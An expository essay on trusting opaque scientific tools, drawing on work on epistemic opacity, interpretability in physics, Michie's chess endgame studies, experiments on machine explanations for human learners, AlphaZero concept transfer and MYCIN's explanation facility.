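# Whether experts can trust scientific tools whose results they cannot follow

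## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Scientists, doctors and mathematicians now rely on computer programs whose workings they cannot follow. These programs suggest diagnoses, predict the shapes of proteins and check proofs too long for anyone to read. Most users are domain experts, meaning people trained in the subject a program is used for but not in how it computes its results. They still have to decide when to act on those results.

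Suppose a biologist studies a fungus that kills wheat. She gives a program the fungus's genome, and it returns the name of one gene and a prediction that a strain without that gene will not infect wheat. Testing the prediction would mean deleting the gene, growing the altered strain and exposing plants to it. This would take months, and her laboratory has the resources for only one such project this year. Should she start the project when the output includes no reasons for the prediction?

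She might want to know whether the prediction is correct, how the program produced it, or why this gene matters to infection by the fungus. An answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, though people often treat it as if it did. The prediction could be correct although nobody can say how the program produced it. The program could be a simple scoring rule that she follows perfectly but that is wrong. Or she could follow a rule that works, such as one that ranks genes by a statistical association, and still learn nothing about what the gene does. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for physics in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*. They write that interpreting an algorithm does not necessarily bring understanding of the phenomenon, and that even an oracle that predicted everything perfectly would leave scientists asking why.

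### What makes a tool opaque

An opaque tool is one whose steps from input to output its user cannot follow or check one by one. The idea comes from work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys thinks most of computational science is essentially opaque to human beings. He dates this situation to the 1940s, because before then scientists could not automate the route from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that they lost access to parts of it.

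Both definitions mention a person, so whether a program is opaque depends on who is using it and what they know at the time. A program can be opaque to the biologist but transparent to an engineer, and it can later become transparent to the biologist too. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step spelled out that another finds too trivial to count. The philosopher Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people differ in what they want from a model as well as in what they know about it, so they can disagree about which elements are relevant at all. All people also share limits on the amount and complexity of information they can take in.

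How to make an opaque tool easier to understand depends on why it is opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who attributes opacity to secrecy, lack of technical training, or scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its owner keeps its workings private. The documentation indicates that they are not especially complex, so disclosure would help a lot. Teaching can overcome a lack of training. Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity that comes from complexity, because experts cannot follow such tools either. If a company published every number inside a large neural network, the network would no longer be secret, but a biologist using it would understand it little better than before.

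Humphreys had described the computations in most simulations as too fast and too complex for people to reproduce or understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that the difficulty comes from complexity rather than speed. Even trivial calculations on a modern computer run too fast to watch, but anyone can read the record afterwards. The record of a complex computation may take longer than a lifetime to read, and a reader who finished it might still not see how the steps combine to give the result. Creel therefore asks what exactly a user fails to know, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

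*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns an input into an output. Climate modellers often lack it. They build a climate model from smaller models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and when the parts do not fit together, programmers add patches that have no theoretical basis and serve only to make the model run. After enough patches, the description of the algorithm may no longer match the program.

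*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that, according to Creel, the cosmology community had been unaware of. The scientists knew what the programs were meant to calculate, but not that the code was failing to calculate it.

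*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of a program, on a particular machine with particular data. Balloon-borne telescopes that measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe fly high enough for cosmic rays to flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. Someone who knew the algorithm and the code thoroughly would find nothing wrong with either. The remedy is to use circuits that resist bit flips and repair those that occur.

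None of the three kinds of transparency guarantees another. Creel treats this as good news, because a user can pursue the kind that the task needs and do without the rest. The biologist will probably never get functional transparency from her program, but she may well be able to find out whether her genome file was complete and whether the program's developers had used any data from fungi like hers.

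### What a trained model is

Most opaque tools in current science are trained models. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), that gives a prediction for an input *x*. The parameters, θ, are numbers set using earlier measurements. A straight line drawn through points on a graph is a model with two parameters, its slope and its height. Newton's law of gravity has one, the constant *G*, which sets the strength of gravity. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions come close to the known answers in a collection of examples.

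On this definition, a neural network differs from Newton's law mainly in size. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines them, applies a simple transformation and passes the result on. The weights are the parameters, and there may be millions or billions of them. A training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error, so nobody writes down a rule for recognising a tumour or an infection gene.

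The resulting opacity is odd because nothing need be hidden. Every operation is elementary arithmetic, and Creel notes that a patient person could trace an image through all the units of a smaller network and arrive at the classification. That person would still not know why the network classifies correctly or how much each unit contributed. Humphreys later called this "representational opacity", a term that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up. It means that nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it makes predictions about.

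A tool's success on its training examples is weak evidence that it will work on other cases. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every training example with its answer. It fits those examples perfectly but cannot predict anything else. A tool is reliable if it gives correct results often enough for the purpose at hand, on cases of a stated kind. Evidence of reliability has to come from cases that were not used in training. A program with an excellent record on yeast may be reliable for that organism but still unproven for the biologist's fungus.

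### Readable models and explanations added later

There are two broad ways to make a trained model less opaque. One is to choose a readable model from the start, simple enough that a person can see how each input changes the output. Examples include a short list of yes-or-no questions and a weighted sum of a few measurements. According to Gambhir and colleagues, the drawback is limited expressivity, meaning that a simple form can capture only simple patterns.

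Or developers can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce an after-the-fact explanation of its outputs. One widely used method, LIME, takes a single case, alters the input slightly in many ways, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to those responses. In a medical example that Creel discusses, the doctor receives a diagnosis of flu and a short list of the factors that counted most: sneezing, headache, and no fatigue.

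LIME's list explains in one sense how the model arrived at flu, because it describes which features of this patient's record moved the output. But the model combined hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, and it never computed the weighted sum from which the list comes. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, whether or not the model is right about the patient. LIME's list is faithful to the model's behaviour near one case, but it doesn't describe the model's internal workings. Wetzel and colleagues go further and warn that this kind of substitute model can be a highly unreliable account of the original, since the two work differently inside.

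Journalists at ProPublica built a model that reproduced the results of the program COMPAS and showed bias against Black people. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected, as Doboszewski and Elder recount, that reproducing the results does not show that COMPAS itself produces them in that way. COMPAS may still be biased, but her objection means that an explanation can fit all the outputs, and convince many readers, without anyone having established that it is faithful. The same doubt applies to the written reasoning of language models. Gambhir and colleagues caution that the steps such a model prints before its answer need not reflect the underlying computation. Readable models are safer in this respect because the user reads the model itself. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, says that these models offer stronger guarantees that the explanation matches the actual decision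 process, though some of them lose predictive power.

To be worth having, an explanation must be usable as well as faithful, meaning that it measurably improves what its intended user can do, such as catching errors or solving new cases. A full printout of the diagnostic system's arithmetic would be completely faithful, but Creel points out that it would be useless to doctors. Creel also describes an explanation that helped its users, a group of engineers at Google. They generated pictures of what an image-recognition network responded to most strongly under the label "dumbbell", and the pictures contained arms. The engineers suspected that the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They probably would never have discovered this from correct classifications alone.

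### Felt trust and justified trust

Confidence in a tool is a state of mind that people can have or lack for poor reasons. Justified trust means relying on a result for good reasons. Creel cites reports of doctors who avoid diagnostic programs because the programs give no explanation, even where they have been shown to reduce error. Those doctors may have too little trust. An explanation can also make it easy to trust a tool too much. Physicists often compute scores that divide a prediction among the model's inputs, and feel reassured when the inputs they expected get the highest scores. Gambhir and colleagues observe that this shows only that the model agrees with prior expectations, not that it is correct. Feeling that one understands is no better a guide, since, as Wetzel and colleagues note, "felt" understanding is not necessarily real understanding.

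People can have good reasons to trust a tool they don't understand. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. 11,482 volunteers went through images by eye and identified 1,488 trails. Astronomers used the volunteers' answers to train an off-the-shelf Google classifier, ran it on the full archive and got 2,487 new candidates. They checked these themselves and confirmed 1,701, of which 670 matched known objects. Nobody needed to know how the classifier worked. It was not especially accurate, since the astronomers confirmed only about two candidates in three. Its raw output would have made a poor catalogue but was reliable enough as a list of places to look, because people who could recognise an asteroid trail had provided the training data and checked the results.

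An astronomer can check a candidate at a desk, but the biologist can check a result only by doing the months of work she is deciding whether to undertake. She therefore has to rely much more on the program's past record. People disagree about whether a good record is enough on its own. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), for example, allows that reliability may be enough for knowledge but holds that understanding is an aim of science in its own right.

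### How much understanding a task needs

Physicists have thought about this in some detail, partly because they use trained models for such different tasks. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish *interpretability*, which is understanding the model's structure and how it produces its output, from *explainability*, which is being able to connect what the model has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. Interpretability corresponds fairly closely to the biologist's question about the program, and explainability to her question about the fungus.

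Some models only speed up a known calculation. Cosmologists and particle physicists, for example, have simulations that they trust but that run very slowly, so they train networks to imitate them with a fraction of the computation. Gambhir and colleagues say that such a network does not need to be highly interpretable. It has to reproduce the simulation's answers, and anyone can test whether it does by running the simulation on a sample of cases. Physicists still need to know where the imitation fails and why, in terms of the physics, but much of that knowledge comes with the original simulation.

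A discovery has no original to compare with. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas and, given data on gravity, returns

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + *α*/*r*³

Only the first term is Newton's. A physicist working before general relativity could have taken the second as a fault in how the program weighs simplicity against fit, as a reason to trust the program less, or as evidence that Newton's theory is incomplete. More tests of predictive accuracy would not show which interpretation is right. The physicist has to be able to read the formula and then compare it with everything else known about gravity. Gambhir and colleagues therefore hold that a genuine discovery needs a high degree of both interpretability and explainability. They also ask whether anyone in high-energy physics has yet learned something new *from* a trained model, rather than *with* one, and answer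 "not yet".

They also call interpretability a necessary part of trusting any model. Doboszewski and Elder disagree, arguing that an opaque method can be trusted wherever other methods provide independent checks, and that there is little need to push for explanations in such settings. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the slow simulation is itself an independent check on its fast imitation, and Doboszewski and Elder would not trust an opaque method without such checks.

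They also describe a case in which opacity does damage. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which makes images of black holes, tested simulations of the hot gas around the one at the centre of our galaxy against eleven observational constraints. No simulation met all eleven. Six appeared to at first, but each failed at least one when the collaboration ran it for longer. The collaboration cannot tell whether the physics in the simulations is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault. Comparing the simulations' results with observations was enough to show that the simulations fail, but not what to repair.

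Because the need for an explanation varies so much, Gambhir and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they would do with one, much as experimenters fix their analysis before they look at the data. If no possible explanation would change a decision, the decision probably doesn't require one. The biologist can apply this test before she asks the program's developers for an explanation. If she would drop the project on learning that the prediction rested on a stretch of genome she knows is badly sequenced, an explanation is worth seeking now. If she would run the experiment whatever she heard, the explanation can wait until the altered fungus has failed to infect the wheat and she wants to know why.

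## A perfect chess table that could not explain itself

When a chess game is down to a few pieces, a computer can make a table of the best move in every position. Such a table is an unusually clear case of a tool that is completely reliable but gives its users no understanding. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, made one for king and queen against king and rook. Programs usually build these tables backwards, starting from positions in which the game is already decided and repeatedly finding the positions one move earlier until they have covered them all. Thompson's table had about 4 million entries, one for each legal position, excluding symmetrical duplicates.

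The player with the queen can force a win from nearly all of these positions, and chess masters can usually do so against a human opponent. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters tried to do it against the table, which supplied the best possible defence. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account of the event by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning. The masters tried many times and could not win. They then asked what ideas lay behind the defence, but could get no explanation from the program or from Thompson. The table contained nothing like the goals and themes that chess players think in, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and Michie concluded that the program had "no conceptual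 interface".

Berliner and Day had good reason to trust the table's moves. They had also learned that their knowledge of the ending, which was enough against people, had gaps, but they could not see from the moves how to fill them.

Longer study helps somewhat. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe work with two more of Thompson's databases. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of two bishops against a knight, but when tested he had mastered it only in part. The researchers then moved on to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked that nobody make public use of their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the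 problem's complexity had awed the players, although busy grandmasters may have had other reasons not to answer.

A table meant to be perfect still needs checking, because the program that computes it may contain errors. The only method Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of was to build a second database from scratch and compare the two. They set out to do this, and moving their software to a new computer exposed discrepancies that took five months to resolve.

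Michie cared about chess endings because he saw the same problem in industry. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a mill in which a hot slab of steel passes through sets of rollers that each make it thinner. Each set has to run faster than the one before, and an error in the speeds can stop the whole line, which is very expensive. The company had accurate mathematical models of the process and put a computer in charge. When performance still fell short, it kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a fault.

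The arrangement failed, as van Emden and Vellino recount. The operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control, so they were tempted to intervene when it was running more accurately than they could have run it themselves. Once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Both errors happened because the operators could not see any difference between good control and bad, which made their right to override the computer of little use.

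### Four programs for one endgame

Michie proposed using chess endings to study programs that people could supervise. There are at least four ways to make a computer play queen against rook perfectly, and van Emden and Vellino compare them.

A *full table* like Thompson's stores every position with its best move. This takes a lot of memory, but the program needs almost no computation because it only has to look up the current position.

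A *full search* stores only the rules of chess. At each turn the program works through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to the end of the game, treating what is good for one player as bad for the other. This takes very little memory but an enormous amount of computation.

*Move rules* compress the table. The programmer gathers all the positions that have the same best move and looks for features they share and other positions lack. A rule that recommends the move whenever those features are present can then replace many entries. Machine learning can help find the features.

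*Subgame rules* shorten the search. A chess expert divides the ending into stages, each with a goal that makes the rest of the win easier. The program uses a few simple criteria to recognise the current stage and searches only far enough to reach that stage's goal. This greatly reduces the search because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Suppose, for illustration, that every turn offers five moves and the win takes 20 turns. A full search would cover 5<sup>20</sup> sequences, or about 95 trillion. Searching four stages of five turns each would cover only 4 × 5<sup>5</sup> sequences, or 12,500.

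| Program | Memory | Computation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Most | Least | No | Yes |
| Move rules | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, if players recognise the features | Yes |
| Subgame rules | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes, if the subgames are few |
| Full search | Least | Most | Yes | No |

If the full table were printed like a telephone directory, anyone could use it by finding a position and playing the move beside it. But an entry does not show why the move is good or how it contributes to checkmate, and a master may even think it a mistake. The table is an unusual opaque tool because a user can follow its only step, the look-up, without understanding the play.

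The program for the full search, by contrast, is so short that a person can easily check that it is correct. But to use it, the person would have to follow moves and countermoves through many layers, and human short-term memory cannot hold more than the first few.

Michie called the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out the *human window*. For this ending, it includes at least some versions of the move rules and the subgame rules. A program can still fall outside this window if an expert divides the ending into so many subgames that nobody can keep track of them all, even though each makes sense. Rules can also become too complicated to understand. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall early programs that learned decision trees, which are branching series of questions, for chess endings. Each question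 in such a tree is simple, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

A program can stay inside the window without being inefficient. Van Emden and Vellino argue that the cheapest computer able to play the ending would run one of the intermediate programs, because one extreme needs too much memory and the other too much computation. They admit that this holds only in an idealised market, since even the cheapest real computers can now run a well-chosen program for any of these endings. The argument is stronger for the full game of chess. A complete table would need about 10<sup>50</sup> entries, and a complete search would take even longer than the infeasible search for a single ending, so every practical program has to condense its knowledge somehow, though not necessarily into concepts that people already have.

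### Making comprehension measurable

In the 1980s Michie wanted researchers to judge a learning program by both its predictive accuracy and how comprehensible its results were. Comprehensibility was harder to measure than accuracy. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), definitions of machine learning in the 1990s therefore tended to keep only accuracy, which ultimately favoured statistical methods. This had some influence on which tools scientists have today.

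Michie also divided learning programs into three grades, which Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. A *weak* learner only has to use data to improve its own performance, so even the best chess player in the world could be one. A *strong* learner must also express what it has learned in symbols that people can understand. An *ultra-strong* learner must do both and teach people to perform the task better themselves.

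This last requirement makes comprehension testable. An ultra-strong learner has to change what a person can do, whereas someone who reads a strong learner's rules may only feel that they make sense. The result also depends on the person, since Baskar and colleagues point out that Michie described intelligibility as a relation between the machine, its message and the person who receives it. The program may represent its knowledge internally in any way, as long as the message lies within the human window.

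Ai and colleagues turned this into a number, the *explanatory effect*. The researchers give one group of people some examples of a task. A comparable group also receives an explanation of what a program learned from the same examples. Both groups then do the task on new cases. With *C*<sub>ex</sub> for the average accuracy of the group that studied the explanation, and *C* for that of the group that had only examples, the effect is

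*E*<sub>ex</sub> = *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C*

Suppose people who study only examples get 60% of new cases right, and people who also study the machine's explanation get 72% right. The explanatory effect is +12 percentage points, and the explanation is beneficial. If the second group had got 51% right, the effect would have been −9 points and the explanation harmful. Researchers also need a statistical test to judge whether such a difference could easily have arisen by chance.

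People learn a good deal from examples alone, so without subtracting the comparison group's result, a researcher could credit the explanation with what people learned by practising. The measure shows whether people can use an explanation, but not whether the explanation accurately describes the program.

The first evidence of ultra-strong learning came from inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples and background facts. A simple rule might be that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Muggleton and colleagues gave people examples of a relational concept, one that depends on how several things are connected. The participants could not work out the concept from the examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the rule that the program had learned. The researchers inferred that some concepts are hard for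 people to discover but easy to understand once explained, which are the concepts a machine's explanation can help with most.

### Correct explanations that made people worse

Ai and colleagues next tried noughts and crosses. Their program, MIPlain, learned to win the game and expressed its strategy as rules about *pairs*. A player has a pair when two of their marks stand in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player should make a single pair, which the opponent has to block, so that the two-move win is available afterwards.

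Three trials with undergraduates, schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. The researchers suspected that the adults already played too well to improve and that the explanations had overwhelmed the children. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by occupying all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

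Each participant answered 15 questions, completed a training session and answered 15 more. The questions showed positions that the participant could win in one, two or three moves. During training everyone learned which moves were right, but only half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had prepared from MIPlain's rules. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

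The explanations helped with wins in two moves, where the group that saw them did better afterwards than the group that did not. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (*p* = 0.028). They made no clear difference to wins in one move. They hurt performance on wins in three moves, where the two groups had started level and the group with explanations got worse (*p* = 0.005).

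The three-move rule did harm even though it was correct and described the strategy that the program had learned. To explain this, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits, similar to Michie's human window but more precise. An explanation does harm if the rule is too complex for people to take in, because they learn only part of it and apply that part wrongly. It brings no benefit if applying the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. That would explain the result for one-move wins, where a player can look for the winning square.

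The evidence for the upper limit is suggestive. The researchers asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing, and estimated from the answers that online workers could manage rules of about two clauses and students about four. The three-move rule has seven clauses. But these answers came from the same experiment as the harmful result, so the estimate is not an independent check on that result. A separate group of students was too small to be conclusive, since the analysis included only nine people, two of whom learned without explanations.

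If a rule is too large to learn at once, a teacher can divide it up. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance. Some learned to merge two sorted collections before learning to sort, and others learned the tasks in the opposite order. People who started with merging, the simpler task, understood more, and some participants rediscovered how to sort a collection by dividing it into parts, sorting those and merging them. Those who also studied explanations of the program's rules adapted their strategies and performed better. How useful an explanation is therefore depends partly on what its reader has just learned.

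In all these studies the experimenters prepared the explanations by hand, which takes expert work for every new subject. Language models could do that work much faster. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* on the task of finding a faulty component in an electrical circuit. A good first test divides the possible locations of the fault into two equal groups. With eight equally likely locations, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information and always leaves four. A test that splits them one and seven yields only about 0.54 bits on average, because it usually leaves seven.

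A logic program learned this strategy, and language models turned its rules into plain English. Other language models scored these explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and rated them higher than the hand-made ones from the earlier studies. The researchers then checked the highest-scoring explanations themselves and chose three without technical errors to use in teaching.

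They recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received the explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy, halving the possibilities, works well in all three tasks. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of them (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

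The researchers also analysed the 56 people who had done well on their first question separately. In this group, the experts' explanations led to better results on circuits than examples alone or the language models' explanations, which again gave no advantage over examples. This analysis was exploratory and sorted people by a single answer, so it needs repeating. The main result is firmer because the researchers had specified the analysis in advance. High scores from the language models had not predicted any benefit to learners. Ai and colleagues suggest that the explanations were too long for such a simple rule and that the scoring criteria did not penalise length.

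### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

In these experiments, a program had learned the rules in logical form, but the strongest chess programs do not produce such rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In Michie's terms it is a weak learner, since it produces moves without reasons. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that the world's best players did not have, and then to teach those players the ideas.

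They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably depend on something that the program had learned late in its training. In each position the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that its search had considered. They assumed that some concept accounted for the choice and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for every position. They therefore looked for a list of weights, *v*, that solves

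minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> subject to *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> is the network's activity along the chosen line and *z*<sup>−</sup> its activity along an inferior one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the inferior one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours solutions in which most weights are zero, so that the concept contains as little irrelevant material as possible.

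This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching. To test whether each concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each one better than patterns from human games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates. Because the comparison used only a sample of human games, a concept could pass the novelty test even if some chess players already knew it.

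Four grandmasters took part. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

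| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the training and 24 of 51 after it. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of the successful concepts involved improving White's pieces while exploiting small weaknesses. In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better game. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster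 solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards. On another concept, which put control of space ahead of the number of pieces, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in a new one afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. Only four players took part, and each attempted so few puzzles that a slightly easier second set could account for much of a player's gain. The training may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think this is less likely with people who search for such moves professionally. All four players saw AlphaZero's calculations, so there was no comparison group, and the gains are not an explanatory effect in the sense of the earlier experiments. Measuring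 that effect would have required similar players who practised on the same puzzles without the calculations, and very few people play chess at that level.

The players also received no description of the concepts, because the method produces only weights and example positions. The researchers wrote descriptions but warned that these may not capture the concepts fully, and that it may be unclear what the positions illustrating a concept have in common. Berliner and Day had asked for the ideas behind the table's defence, whereas the grandmasters received well-chosen examples and seem to have learned something from them that nobody has yet fully described.

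## MYCIN: a medical program built to answer "why?"

Thompson's table gave the chess masters in Toronto no reasons because nobody had designed it to. In the same decade, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN, a medical program that could explain its reasoning. It gave advice on severe infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis, which affects the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN worked out which organisms might be responsible and recommended drugs that would act against them. Doctors often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism.

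Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules, which the team drew from specialists in infectious disease. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes a common cause of meningitis.

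MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It found the rules that could settle the identity and checked their conditions. If it could not yet judge a condition, that condition became a new goal, and the program looked for rules to settle it. When it had no rule for a goal, it asked the doctor. Each question therefore served a goal, which the program could report.

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a *certainty factor*. It expresses how much more strongly a specialist would believe the conclusion after learning that the conditions hold. If the numbers were pure probabilities, the factor would be roughly

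CF = [*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)] / [1 − *P*(*h*)]

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand and *P*(*h*|*e*) its probability given the evidence. In other words, it is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of *Neisseria* at 20% before seeing the stain and the shape, and at 84% afterwards. The evidence has removed 64 of the 80 points of doubt, so the factor is 0.8. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Two weak rules at 0.1 each gave 0.19, just short of the 0.2 that a possible cause needed for further consideration.

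These numbers were cruder than they look. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on the project, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), concedes that their original justification from probability theory was flawed. The factors also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. The specialists needed only four or five levels of certainty, and the advice did not depend on precise values.

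### Asking why and how

Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then displays Rule 037, which states that if these facts hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

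The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up a level. It displays the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW the program reached its conclusion about oxygen. The program cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 to this conclusion and 0.2 to the possibility that the organism lives only without oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW it got the result of the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

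This took surprisingly little machinery. During a consultation, the program kept a record of each goal, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. It moved up this record to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 standard components, each with a template for turning it into English, so they did not have to write a separate explanation for every rule. The program's explanations were faithful because they listed the rules it had applied. Users cannot assume that the written reasoning of today's AI systems is faithful in this way.

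The wish for explanation influenced the design from the start. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the book, lists seven things the team thought doctors would require, including explanations good enough for a doctor to decide whether to follow the program's advice. It says these requirements "largely account for" the choice of rules, which the team made after first trying a network of linked concepts. Rules also suited the specialists, who could not list everything they knew but could state and criticise one rule at a time while discussing a difficult patient.

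The part of MYCIN that chose the drugs did not fit this scheme. The team first wrote it as ordinary program code, and the program could not justify its choice of treatment as it justified its diagnoses. A few years later William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, rewrote this part so that an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them. The original code could already choose drugs, and he rewrote it to make the choice explainable.

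### How good the advice was, and what doctors wanted

An early evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded evaluation, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (first published in 1979). A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment based on the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program.

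| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

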